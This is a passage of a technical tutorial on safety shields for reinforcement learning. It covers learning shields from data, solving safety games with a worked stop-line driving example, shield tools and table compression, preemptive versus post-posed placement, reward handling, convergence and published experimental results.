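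With little data, the program would merge distinct points and block harmless actions, so Waga and colleagues allow a merge only if a long enough sequence of events supports it. They also treat every action the agent has not yet tried as safe, because otherwise the shield would block everything new and the agent would learn nothing. As a result, the agent usually has to hit a wall before the shield can start to keep it away from walls.

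Waga and colleagues prove that their shield is correct if the learned automaton is an abstraction of the real system, the same condition as in the theorem for handwritten models. An engineer vouches for this condition before training starts when the model is handwritten, but Waga and colleagues can guarantee it for a learned model only in the limit, and only if the agent eventually tries every available action in long enough episodes. They also assume that the agent's and environment's actions together determine the result of each step.

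The method reduced accidents without eliminating them. In a car-racing simulation, where an accident meant spinning off the road, training with the learned shield had about 77% fewer episodes with an accident than training without a shield. In a small grid with a second robot that moved at random, the reduction was only about 20%, from 6,996 episodes to 5,623. Learning a model also added about two and a half hours to the training for a version of the 480-pixel car with labels for 60-pixel squares and eight headings, compared with the two seconds that Alshiekh and colleagues needed with a given model.

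*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) takes a similar approach but learns a probabilistic model. Its method alternates between exploring, learning the model and computing a shield. The first model has a single state and the first shield allows every action, so the first round of exploration has no protection.

More recent methods start from more knowledge. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the engineer knows which results each action can have and only has to learn how likely they are. That is a large assumption, since the possible results are exactly what an absolute shield needs. The method estimates a range for each probability from the agent's experience. Suppose an action leads to a violation with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses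 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it.

The cautious shield can get stuck because blocking an action also keeps the agent from collecting data that might show the action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose at random among all actions, including forbidden ones, in 5% of the steps. This design accepts violations during training. After training, in a task with a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, 40% of episodes were unsafe without a shield and none were unsafe with it. In an aircraft task, however, about 8% of episodes remained unsafe with the shield, although the target was at most 5%. In that task, there was rarely an action within the shield's limit, so the shield mostly allowed the safest ones available.

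Only one of the three estimation methods compared gives a guarantee from a finite amount of data. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. This bound requires about 26,500 observations of the same action in the same state to estimate a single probability to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. A shield needs all its probabilities to be accurate at once, which takes more observations.

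In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) collect the data before the agent starts, from earlier runs or a simulator. They compute the shield for the worst probabilities within the estimated ranges. At a confidence level the engineer chooses, the risk of a violation stays below the set limit during and after training. They also show that the risk can exceed the limit when a shield is based on single best estimates.

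This guarantee is useful but weaker than the original one. An absolute shield relies on statements such as "no car brakes harder than this", which no finite number of observations can prove. Those limits still have to come from physics, or the guarantee holds only with a certain confidence.

### Checking a model before computing the shield

An engineer can test a model for some faults before computing a shield. In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Gu (2024) used UPPAAL, a program that searches all the states of a model, on a scenario of a car turning left at a junction. Gu checked whether any drive avoids collisions and stays on the road, and whether such a drive can also reach the destination. The two checks together took less than 3 seconds, while computing the shield took about 35 seconds.

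If no collision-free drive exists, there is no point in looking for a shield. Finding one collision-free drive does not prove that a shield exists, because a shield must prevent collisions whatever the other vehicles may do. This difference matters little in Gu's scenario, where the other vehicles follow fixed paths, but it would matter if they could choose their moves. If a safe drive exists but a shield does not, Gu suggests letting the car make decisions more often or changing its available actions.

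The study also shows that a shielded car can get too close to another vehicle when the model's numbers are coarse. UPPAAL cannot search a model that contains floating-point numbers, so Gu's model stores each value as an integer that represents it to a fixed number of decimal places. Gu reduced the precision from four decimal places to one and lengthened the interval between sensor readings to two time units, then simulated 100 shielded drives in each of three settings. The distance to another vehicle sometimes fell below the chosen threshold in two of the settings, but never in the third, which Gu kept for the later experiments.

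According to Gu, the numbers were too coarse and the readings too far apart, so the car could miss the critical moment if it fell between two readings. For example, at 15 metres per second, a car covers 30 metres in two seconds and can cross another car's path without appearing there in any reading.

The threshold in these simulations was three times the distance that Gu counts as a collision, and the shield's rule was only to avoid collisions and stay on the road, so drives that fell below the threshold did not necessarily break that rule. But they show that the margin can shrink unnoticed, because the proof covers only the rounded values at the moments when the car takes a reading.

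## Computing the safe actions by solving a game

Once the engineer has a safety automaton for the rules and an abstraction of the car and the traffic, a program can combine them into a safety game, in which the environment tries to force a violation and the car tries to avoid one forever. The program solves the game by finding every state from which the car can avoid a violation whatever the environment does. These states make up the winning region, and the shield is a table of the actions that keep the car inside it.

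### The product game

Alshiekh and colleagues build the game as a product of the two machines. A game state g is a pair (q, m), where q is the current state of the safety automaton and m is the current state of the abstraction. In each turn, the environment chooses a label l, which is what the shield observes, and the car then chooses an action a. Both machines read l and a and move on:

δ((q, m), l, a) = (δ_rules(q, l, a), δ_model(m, l, a))

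A game state is unsafe if the safety automaton is in its error state and the abstraction is not. Every other game state is safe, including those where the abstraction is in its own error state.

For the water tank, the product has 602 states. Solving the game gives the limit of 93 litres for opening the valve and a lower limit of 4 litres, until which the shield keeps the valve open. The lower limit is needed because the valve, once closed, must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can flow out, and the tank must not run dry.

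For the car at the stop line, the product is simply the 44-state model with its error state.

### Growing the set of dangerous states

The algorithm works backwards from the violations:

1. Put every unsafe state into a set D of dangerous states.
2. Find all states outside D in which every action of the car lets the environment reach a state in D. Add them to D.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing. The set D has then reached a fixpoint, and the winning region W consists of all the states outside it.
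4. For each game state g in W and each label l, store the allowed actions:

λ(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

In step 2 the car acts and the environment replies, while in the product each turn begins with the environment's label. The game is the same because labels and actions alternate in both. The car knows the current label when it acts but not the next one, so it has to be prepared for any possible next label. In the product, g enters D if there is a label l for which δ(g, l, a) lies in D for every action a.

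Könighofer and colleagues work through the algorithm for a drone that flies beside a building in a southwest wind. In one cell next to the building, the drone can fly north or east, but either way the wind may carry it northeast into the wall, so the cell is dangerous. Further rounds of the algorithm add the cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps.

To avoid re-examining every state in every round, an efficient program keeps a counter for each state that records how many of its actions are still harmless. When a state enters D, the program follows its incoming edges backwards and lowers the counters of the states where they begin. A state whose counter reaches zero also enters D. The program handles each edge of the game graph only once, so the running time is O(|V| + |E|) for |V| states and |E| edges, the bound that *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020)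 gives for safety games. In game theory, D is called the attractor of the unsafe states, and *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) also gives a linear bound for computing attractors.

The graph can still be huge, as it was for the platoon, but the stop-line game has only 44 · 3 = 132 edges, few enough to solve by hand.

### The stop line, round by round

At the start, D contains only the error state. Round one adds the states in which even braking takes the car across the line. A car that brakes at speed 2 still moves one cell, so (distance, speed) = (0,2) is dangerous. A car that brakes at speed 3 moves two cells, so (0,3) and (1,3) are also dangerous.

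Round two adds (2,3), because braking there leads to (0,2), which is already in D, and the other two actions cross the line immediately. Round three adds no states. A car at (3,3), for example, can still stop in time by braking to (1,2), then (0,1), then (0,0). The algorithm ends with 4 dangerous states and 40 winning ones.

The result fits a simple formula. A car that brakes all the way from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 cells, so the winning region is

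d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

An action that leads to the new speed v′ uses up v′ cells and must leave enough room to stop from v′. It is therefore safe if d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2. The new speeds 1, 2 and 3 require distances of at least 1, 3 and 6 cells, which gives the whole shield:

| Distance in cells | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hold | brake | dangerous | dangerous |
| 1–2 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake | dangerous |
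| 3–5 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 6–10 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold |

(Braking at speed 0 and accelerating at speed 3 have the same effect as holding, so the table leaves them out.)

At (5,3) the shield allows only braking, while at (6,3) the car may still hold its speed. A one-step-ahead check would also allow the car to hold its speed at (5,3), since it would reach (2,3), still behind the line. From there it would cross the line even with full braking.

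The shield leaves the agent free to choose any action in 28 of the 40 winning states. An agent that starts at (10,3) and always picks the fastest allowed action passes through (7,3), (4,3), (2,2), (1,1) and (0,1), and stops exactly at the line.

So far the environment has had no choices. Suppose now that the brakes may fail in one step of the approach, so that a car that tries to brake keeps its speed for that step. The model must then record whether the failure has happened, which doubles the number of states to 88. While the failure is still possible, the car needs v(v + 1)/2 cells to be safe, or 6 cells at top speed instead of 3. The program finds this larger margin by checking both outcomes of every attempt to brake, without needing the worst moment for a failure as an input.

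### Why the shield keeps its promises

The proof of correctness is by induction on the steps of the drive. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in W, so a car that starts a step in W also ends it there. W contains no unsafe state, so the car can break a rule only after the abstraction has reached its error state, which never happens if the abstraction is sound. The proof also assumes that the drive begins in W, that the shield receives the correct label in time, and that the car carries out the action.

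The shield must also never forbid every action at once, which would be a deadlock. If some label left the car in state g with no action leading into W, the algorithm would have added g to D. This part of the proof concerns only the finite graph, so it does not depend on how well the model describes the road, but it does require the list of actions to be right. If the shield allows only "brake" and the agent's software does not offer that action at that moment, the agent is stuck.

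To prove minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues use an MDP in which every next label that the abstraction allows is equally likely. A forbidden action leads to a state that entered D in some round k, and from that state the environment can force a violation with k suitable labels. If at most n labels are possible at each step, a suitable sequence occurs by chance with a probability of at least 1/nᵏ, whatever the agent does. With four labels and three rounds, this lower bound is 1/64.

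This proof requires a safety specification, because a violation that never appeared within finitely many steps would have no such k. It also assumes that nothing is known beyond the abstraction and the past observations.

### Paradise states

When the abstraction fails and the game counts as won, the shield is in what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state".

On a wet road this can happen quickly. A car at (10,3) brakes but keeps its speed. The model predicts (8,2), but the shield observes (7,3), which the model does not allow as a next state. The shield moves to the paradise state and from then on permits the car to accelerate towards the line. Yet (7,3) is a winning state, and if the brakes work again in the next step, the car can stop four cells before the line.

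In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) trace this behaviour to specifications of the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". Such a specification is true whenever the assumptions fail. Their example is a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at the same time. If too many arrive, the system may stop serving all of them without violating its specification, although it would be far better to ignore the extra planes or respond a little more slowly.

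At the stop line, the remedy is easy because the label (d, v) contains the complete state of the model. The shield needs no memory and can look up the current label in the table at every step. After the skid, it would use the entry for (7,3) and go on protecting the car. A shield that must track something, such as how long ago the last lane change began, needs extra transitions from the failed assumption back to a suitable winning state. Bloem and colleagues describe such recovery transitions, which help only where the car can still keep the rules.

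If the skid ends in a dangerous state, the table has no allowed action, and the engineer must have chosen a fallback separately. The software library in Pranger and Könighofer (2026), *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, automatically allows the actions with the lowest risk of a violation. This does not help much in a game without probabilities. At (2,3) all three actions are certain to end in a violation, so the library would allow them all. Braking is still the sensible choice, because the car then crosses the line at 5 metres per second instead of 15, but the red-light rule does not include this preference, so the engineer has to specify it.

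A gap in the model can also make the program count an unsafe state as winning when it solves the game. Suppose the engineer forgets to enter any possible result for holding at (2,3). The program then treats whatever follows as impossible and counts it as a win for the car. Because (2,3) is now a winning state, the shield allows holding at (5,3). At (2,3) it allows only holding, which takes the car over the line at full speed. Bloem and colleagues compare such a win to a coach who promises victory if no player gets injured, and then injures one. An engineer can catch these gaps by checking that every action in every state has at least one possible result.

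### Tools, inputs and computing times

Engineers rarely have to program the algorithm themselves. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) presented the first tool made for computing shields. The tool builds on Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in finite models. The user describes the game in the modelling language of PRISM-games, another such program, by listing the players, variables and possible moves, and adds a formula such as "no crash within the next 14 steps". The user also sets how much risk the shield accepts, which can be none. The output lists the allowed actions for every state. For a warehouse robot that must not collide with other robots, the models had between 5,184 and 186,624 states, depending on the number of shelves.

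Until recently, users had to write their own code to load this list into their training software. Pranger and Könighofer's library, TEMPESTPY, removes that step. It takes the PRISM model, the safety property as a line of text and the risk limit, and attaches the resulting shield to any learning task that uses Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning.

The user also supplies a short function that translates each observation into the model's variables. In the stop-line example, it would turn a measured distance of 29 metres into 5 cells. If it rounded up to 6 instead, the shield would let a car at top speed keep going at that speed when it has to brake.

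TEMPESTPY automatically generates the model for a family of small grid worlds. In one of them, an adversary patrols the grid and the agent has to reach a goal without being caught. An agent with a shield that accepted no risk quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary, while an agent without a shield was still getting caught at the end of training. TEMPESTPY can only handle small models because it stores every state individually. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add more compact methods.

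The UPPAAL tools instead have the user draw the car and its surroundings as automata with clocks and, if necessary, equations of motion. UPPAAL TIGA solves games in which the timing of the moves matters, and UPPAAL STRATEGO trains an agent under the resulting restrictions. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents the newest of these tools. The user writes a single query that contains the safety rule and, for each relevant variable, a range and a number of cells. The tool then runs the same fixpoint computation on the resulting grid. It finds the transitions between cells by simulation, so its shields are safe only with statistical confidence.

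The user must also decide how the tool handles the system leaving the grid. By default, it reports an error. The user can instead count everything outside the grid as always safe, which creates another paradise state, or as always unsafe, which makes the shield stricter.

Brorholt and colleagues report these results for four test models:

| Model | Cells | Time to compute the shield | Regions after merging |
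|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |
| Walk against the clock | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 |
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 |

The converter has about a tenth as many cells as the ball but took more than six times as long. The tool simulated each sampled state 20 times for the converter, because its behaviour is so random, and only once for the ball. Building the graph therefore seems to take much more time than solving the game on it.

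Extra rules in a specification can affect the time needed to compute a shield more than the size of the map does. In the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, a shield for 15 by 9 cells with a moving opponent took 0.6 seconds to compute. A shield for 9 by 9 cells, which also had to keep the robot from staying on a bomb for more than two steps, took 2 seconds.

### When the table is too large

A table with a million rows may not fit on a small computer in a car. Neighbouring cells often have the same allowed actions, so a program can shrink the table by merging them into larger blocks. The merged shield behaves exactly like the original, and for the bouncing ball it is about 480 times smaller (see the last column of the results above).

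Another option is a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes/no tests on individual bits of the state, with identical parts stored only once. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019), in *SOS*, started with an adaptive cruise control strategy that had 5,931,154 entries. Binary decision diagrams reduced it to between 3,470 and 4,742 nodes, and a decision tree, which can test whole quantities such as speed, reduced it to 2,713.

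Knowledge of the physics can shrink the table further. The stop-line shield can be stored as just three minimum distances, 1, 3 and 6. Ashok and colleagues did something similar for cruise control, using questions such as how long the front car would take to reach its minimum speed, and needed only 25 nodes.

If an exact version is still too large, the engineer can merge rows that differ and keep only the actions that all of them allow. The shield stays correct but interferes more than necessary. For example, merging the last two rows of the stop-line table would force a car at top speed to brake even ten cells from the line.

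If the program runs out of time or memory before it solves the game, the model has to be made smaller. A better choice of variables can shrink it a lot. When Brorholt and colleagues described the bouncing ball by its energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity, they needed 1,300 cells and 5 seconds of computation. The program can also skip the complete table and examine only the states just ahead of the car while the car is driving.

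### Recognising a wrong solution

Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, point out a difficulty with computing a system from its specification. Someone who checks a finished system against a specification can ask which one is wrong when they disagree. Synthesis starts with only the specification, so any mistake in it ends up in the shield.

The most obvious sign of a mistake is a winning region that is empty or excludes the starting state. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) write in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* that a common reason is incomplete assumptions about the environment. As a first step towards making the specification achievable, their algorithm looks for a smallest set of environment moves that must be removed from the game graph.

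Without such an assumption, the shield in the failing-brakes example never lets the car start. If the brakes can fail at every step instead of just once, the environment can keep any moving car moving until it crosses the line, so the winning region contains only the 11 states in which the car stands still. Ruling out a second failure makes driving possible again, but the people who build and maintain the actual brakes have to judge whether that assumption is true of them.

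The grid may also be too coarse. In Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, a cruise control model with about 190,000 cells had no safe action in the starting state. Halving the cell width produced 1.5 million cells and a usable shield, which took 13 to 36 minutes to compute, depending on the number of simulations per cell. It is therefore worth trying a finer grid before weakening a rule.

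A shield that never acts is harder to notice, because everything appears to work. Suppose the engineer writes the stop-line model so that the distance can never fall below 0, perhaps to avoid negative numbers. No car in this model can cross the line, so the program classifies all 44 states as winning and the shield allows every action in each of them. The engineer can catch the error by checking a few states with known answers. For example, a car at the line at top speed should be in a dangerous state, but the program classifies that state as winning.

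Ehlers and Raman also recommend removing one assumption at a time and solving the game again. If a shield for following another car still exists without the assumed limit on how hard that car can brake, the assumption was unnecessary, and the rule about keeping a distance may not enforce what the engineer intended.

Test drives can reveal further mistakes if the agent behaves badly enough. Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields with an agent that chose its actions at random, because a trained agent may have learned to avoid danger and would then barely test the shield. For the bouncing ball, they ran a million episodes. The simulator for these drives should not share its code with the model behind the shield. A simulator that shared the faulty stop-line model, for example, would never show even a random driver running the red light.

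## Placing the shield before or after the agent

Once the table of safe actions has been computed, the engineer can connect it to the agent in two ways. A preemptive shield sits before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield sits after the agent and replaces the action it has chosen if that action is unsafe. Both placements permit the same driving, but the choice between them affects what the agent learns and which learning algorithms can work with the shield.

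### One time step with each shield

Take the stop-line car at (5,3), which is 25 metres from the line at top speed, with an agent that prefers to hold its speed. With a preemptive shield, the time step runs like this:

1. The shield reads the label (5,3) and finds one safe action in its table.
2. It sends the agent the list {brake}.
3. The agent, which has also read the state, chooses from the list and so brakes.
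4. The car moves to (3,2). The agent receives the new state and the reward, and the shield records the chosen action to keep its own state up to date.

With a post-posed shield, the agent moves first:

1. The agent reads the state and proposes "hold".
2. The shield reads the label and the proposal, and finds that holding leads to the dangerous state (2,3).
3. It sends "brake" to the car instead.
4. The car moves to (3,2). The agent receives the new state, the reward and the name of the action that the car carried out.

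Alshiekh and colleagues build both shields from the same solved game. For a game state g and a label l, the preemptive shield hands the agent the stored set of allowed actions, λ(g, l). The post-posed shield also reads the proposed action a and outputs a single action:

a if a ∈ λ(g, l), and otherwise a substitute a′ ∈ λ(g, l)

Both shields use the same set of safe actions, so a policy that chooses only safe actions drives the same way with either shield or with none.

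At (5,3) the car brakes under either placement because only one action is safe. Where several actions are safe, the placement can change how the car drives. At (4,2), for example, the car may brake or hold. If the agent prefers to accelerate, a preemptive shield lets it choose between braking and holding, while a post-posed shield chooses for it.

### Masking the agent's choices

A preemptive shield only works with a learning algorithm that can take a list of allowed actions as an extra input. The usual technique is action masking. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes how masking changes the two most common families of algorithms.

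In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. With a mask, the agent explores by choosing at random among the safe actions, and otherwise takes the safe action with the highest estimate. After each step, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum covers only the actions a′ that are safe there.

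A programmer could easily forget this restriction in the target. Suppose the car holds its speed at (8,3) and arrives at (5,3), where the network estimates 4 for braking and 9 for holding. The car can never hold at (5,3), so no experience will correct the 9. If the target used the 9, the agent would overestimate the value of holding at (8,3), and the error would spread to earlier states.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network that gives each action a probability, and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The mask sets the probability of every unsafe action to 0 and divides the others by their sum. If the network gives 20% to braking, 30% to holding and 50% to accelerating at (4,2), the masked policy brakes 40% of the time and holds 60% of the time. PPO assumes that the current policy produced the data it learns from, and this remains true because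 the mask is part of the policy. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) reports that earlier work showed policy-gradient updates remain valid when the mask depends only on the state.

At (5,3), the masked policy always brakes, whatever scores the network gives the actions, so the step gives PPO no signal to change those scores. The network may still score holding highest there when training ends. If someone then removed the mask, the car could run the red light.

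Masking is much harder when the agent controls steering and throttle directly, because a shield cannot check infinitely many actions one by one. Krasowski and colleagues propose a mask that compresses the full range of commands into the safe range. If the steering angle can range from −30 to 30 degrees but only −10 to 10 degrees is safe, a command of 15 degrees becomes 5 degrees.

The method requires the full range of actions and the safe range to be boxes with the same centre, which rules out some ordinary situations. Suppose a car can accelerate at anything from −5 to 5 m/s², and only braking at 3 m/s² or more is safe. The full range is centred on 0, which lies outside the safe range of −5 to −3 m/s². Safe steering angles also depend on the throttle, so the safe combinations of the two rarely form a box.

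An engineer can avoid the problem by offering the agent a few fixed commands, but this makes control less precise. Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2022 driving study by Wang in which a masked agent with three actions was worse at reaching its goal than an agent with continuous control whose unsafe commands were corrected afterwards. They suspect the masked agent did worse because three actions were too few.

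### Choosing the substitute

A post-posed shield works with any learning algorithm, but it needs a rule for replacing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues let the shield substitute any safe action, as long as it always chooses the same one in the same situation.

Even a safe substitute can make the car drive badly. Suppose the shield always substitutes "brake" at the stop line, and the agent always asks for the highest speed. From (10,3), the car passes through (7,3), (4,3) and (2,2) to (1,1). There the agent proposes to accelerate, which would take the car over the line, so the shield brakes and the car stops 5 metres short. In the next step accelerating is safe, so the car sets off again, then stops at the line one second later. If the shield had chosen "hold" at (1,1), the car would have rolled up to the line without the extra stop.

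*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the risk that the system will oscillate at the edge of the safe region as a general weakness of shields that intervene only when the agent is about to do something unsafe.

Alshiekh and colleagues suggest letting the agent submit a ranked list instead of a single action. The shield carries out the first safe action on the list and substitutes its own only if none is safe. With the ranking "accelerate, hold, brake", the car at (1,1) holds its speed. If the list always contains every action, the car drives exactly as if the agent chose its highest-ranked action from a preemptive shield's list.

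The software library by Pranger and Könighofer lets the user decide how the shield chooses a replacement action. The shield can use a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. It can also pick a safe action at random, which makes the agent explore more.

For continuous controls, the shield can replace the agent's proposal with the closest safe command, a method called projection. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse a side effect that they call action aliasing. If the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more, proposals to brake at 2 m/s² and to accelerate at 4 m/s² both become braking at 3 m/s². Both proposals earn the same reward, so the agent does not learn that the first was closer to being safe. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction.

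An engineer can also build the projection into the policy network, so that the training algorithm calculates how each correction depends on the proposed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this gives the same optimal values as treating the projection as part of the environment. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was inside the network, because the projection removes part of the gradient, which the algorithm uses to adjust the policy. With suitable extra terms in the training objective, however, this design matched or outperformed the other.

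Projection replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, which lies at the edge of the safe set, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the car with very little room. Small numerical errors can then leave the optimisation problem without a solution. After testing projection, Krasowski and colleagues advise against it unless the engineer already has a suitable optimisation problem from another controller.

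### Rewarding an action that the car never carried out

When a post-posed shield replaces "hold" with "brake" at (5,3), the reward that follows results from braking. The agent can use that reward to update its estimate for braking, but it also needs a rule for "hold". Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options.

The agent can give the rejected action a negative reward. It then learns that holding at (5,3) is bad without ever crossing the line. But it isn't guaranteed to unlearn every unsafe action by the end of training. A network generalises between similar states, and holding is both safe and fast at (6,3), one cell further back, so the network may well assign a high value to holding at (5,3) too.

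Alternatively, the agent can credit the rejected action with the substitute's reward. "Hold" and "brake" then have the same value at (5,3) because both make the car brake, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer either. An agent trained this way may propose unsafe actions all the time and still drive perfectly behind the shield.

Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. If the agent proposes a ranked list of actions, the engineer's chosen option applies to every rejected action on it, so the agent can update several actions in one step. For example, if it proposes "hold, accelerate" at (5,3), the shield rejects both and brakes, and the agent learns about all three actions.

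Sources disagree about whether a shield can ever be removed. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) says that it may be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy, or kept as a monitor. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out that an agent that keeps exploring after training may violate the safety rules, and that its reward may not cover them. For a small model such as the stop line, an engineer could check the finished policy in all 40 winning states. If the policy chooses a safe action in each of them, it no longer needs the shield, as long as the model is right. No such list of states exists for a neural network that reads camera images, so its shield should stay.

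The choice of reward also has to suit the learning algorithm. Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action the shield chose, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says the network that estimates returns should learn from the executed action. This suits deep Q-learning, which can learn from actions another policy selected. PPO is designed to learn from its own policy's data. If that policy would brake at (5,3) only once in a hundred times but the record shows it braking every time, the record misrepresents the policy. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and using the executed action only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's data.

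In principle, the penalty does not change which policy is best, because the best safe policy proposes only safe actions and so never incurs the penalty. But the penalty can influence which policy the agent finds in limited training time.

### When learning still converges

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in any MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues show that they still do so with a shield, because the shield and the road together form another MDP. For a post-posed shield, each state of this new MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is the state of the road and q is the state of the shield. When the agent proposes an action a, the shield turns it into a safe action b(s, q, a), and the probabilities and the reward are those of b:

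P′(s′ | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, b(s, q, a))

R′((s, q), a) = R(s, b(s, q, a))

The shield's next state follows from q, the label and the executed action. A preemptive shield gives an even simpler MDP, with the unsafe actions removed from each state.

The argument requires the agent to see the automaton's state q as well as s. The stop-line shield has no memory, so the distance and speed are enough. The automaton for the lane-change rule has three states, Free, Wait 2 and Wait 1. In the same traffic, the shield allows a proposed lane change in Free but replaces it in Wait 2. An agent that sees only the traffic cannot tell these cases apart, so from its point of view the environment is no longer an MDP. The engineer can fix this by adding q to the agent's input. An agent that has finished learning does not need to see q for the car to be safe.

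The rule for choosing substitutes must also stay the same throughout training. It can be random if its probabilities for each state and ranking are fixed. A human safety driver who becomes more relaxed over the weeks would break this condition, as would a shield recomputed from new data, such as the learned shields of Waga and colleagues.

A shield that chooses the safe action with the highest Q-value follows a rule that changes as the agent learns, because learning changes the Q-values. The same choice can be made with a fixed rule if the agent submits a list of actions ranked by Q-value. The ranking is then part of the agent's action, and the shield always carries out the first safe action on the list.

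If a shield has to change during training, the engineer can show the changes to the agent. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the shield starts with cautious bounds on unknown quantities and improves them during an episode, which gradually allows bolder actions. Each improvement uses part of a safety budget that limits the total risk of error. The agent always sees the current bounds and the remaining budget, so neither is a hidden cause of different results.

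Convergence does not guarantee a good final policy, but Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that with a perfect filter, the final policy is as good as the best safe policy. A perfect filter replaces an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe for ever. The filter leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so the agent can do at least as well as that policy. It can't do better, because every action that passes the filter is safe.

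A shield computed from a coarse abstraction is not perfect in this sense. If its model always assumes wet asphalt, for example, the agent converges to the best policy among those that brake early in all weather. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) reports the same effect in business planning problems with masks based on human rules of thumb. The masks helped most early in learning, but overly strict masks kept the agent from finding the optimal policy.

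Under the theorem, a shielded learning algorithm keeps whatever convergence guarantee it already had. Q-learning with a table converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the updates shrink at a suitable rate. Deep Q-learning and PPO with large networks have no general convergence guarantee even without a shield, so the theorem doesn't give them one. The theorem also covers only the long run, so how quickly a shielded agent learns has to be measured in experiments.

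### What the experiments found

The founding paper from 2017 tested shields on several tasks, including driving a car around a block in the 480-pixel area. The driving agent was a deep Q-network with three hidden layers. It received a reward for each clockwise step and a penalty for each anticlockwise one, and a crash led to a penalty and a restart. Without a shield, the agent improved but was still crashing at the end. The shielded agent, which received no penalty for corrected actions, learned faster and never crashed.

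The paper also included two grid worlds, where a robot used a Q-table to learn to visit coloured regions in a given order. In the larger one, with 15 by 9 cells and a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions under a post-posed shield and received no penalty for rejected ones found the optimal path. Agents that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on longer paths. In the smaller grid, a large penalty kept an unshielded agent from reaching the maximum reward, but a shielded agent that ranked three actions and received penalties reached it.

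Shielded agents also learned faster in the water tank, while in the Atari game Seaquest the shield prevented violations without changing the score. These results show that a shield doesn't have to slow down learning, but Alshiekh and colleagues don't report the number of repeated runs. They also don't compare the two placements in the driving task, although they computed both shields for it.

The terms "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" can mislead because they have two meanings. Könighofer and colleagues use them for placing the shield before or after the agent. In their 2023 study, Brorholt and colleagues instead use them for when the shield is active. Their pre-shield is present from the start of training, and their post-shield is added only after training.

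The two placements were compared on five models, including a cruise control task in which a car follows another as closely as possible without hitting it. Every agent was trained ten times, with penalties for violations ranging from 0 to 1,000, and each was tested on 1,000 runs. Agents without a shield had the lowest costs when the penalty was low, but they violated the safety rules. Among the safe agents, those trained with the shield did better.

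For cruise control, Brorholt and colleagues also tried to rescue the agent that had trained without a shield by improving the choice of substitutes. This table shows the results after 12,000 training episodes:

| Shield | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Added after training, random safe substitute | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Added after training, substitutes chosen for few interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
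| Added after training, substitutes chosen for low cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Added after training, substitutes by the agent's preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Present during training | 6,912 | – |

Choosing better substitutes reduced the cost by 5% at most, while training with the shield reduced it by 39%. This is probably because an agent trained alone learns a way of driving that the shield later interrupts, and each interruption leaves the car in a situation the agent hadn't planned for. However, the agent trained with the shield also had a preemptive shield, whereas the others had their actions corrected. The experiment therefore changed both when the shield was introduced and where it was placed, so we can't tell how much of the 39% is due to each.

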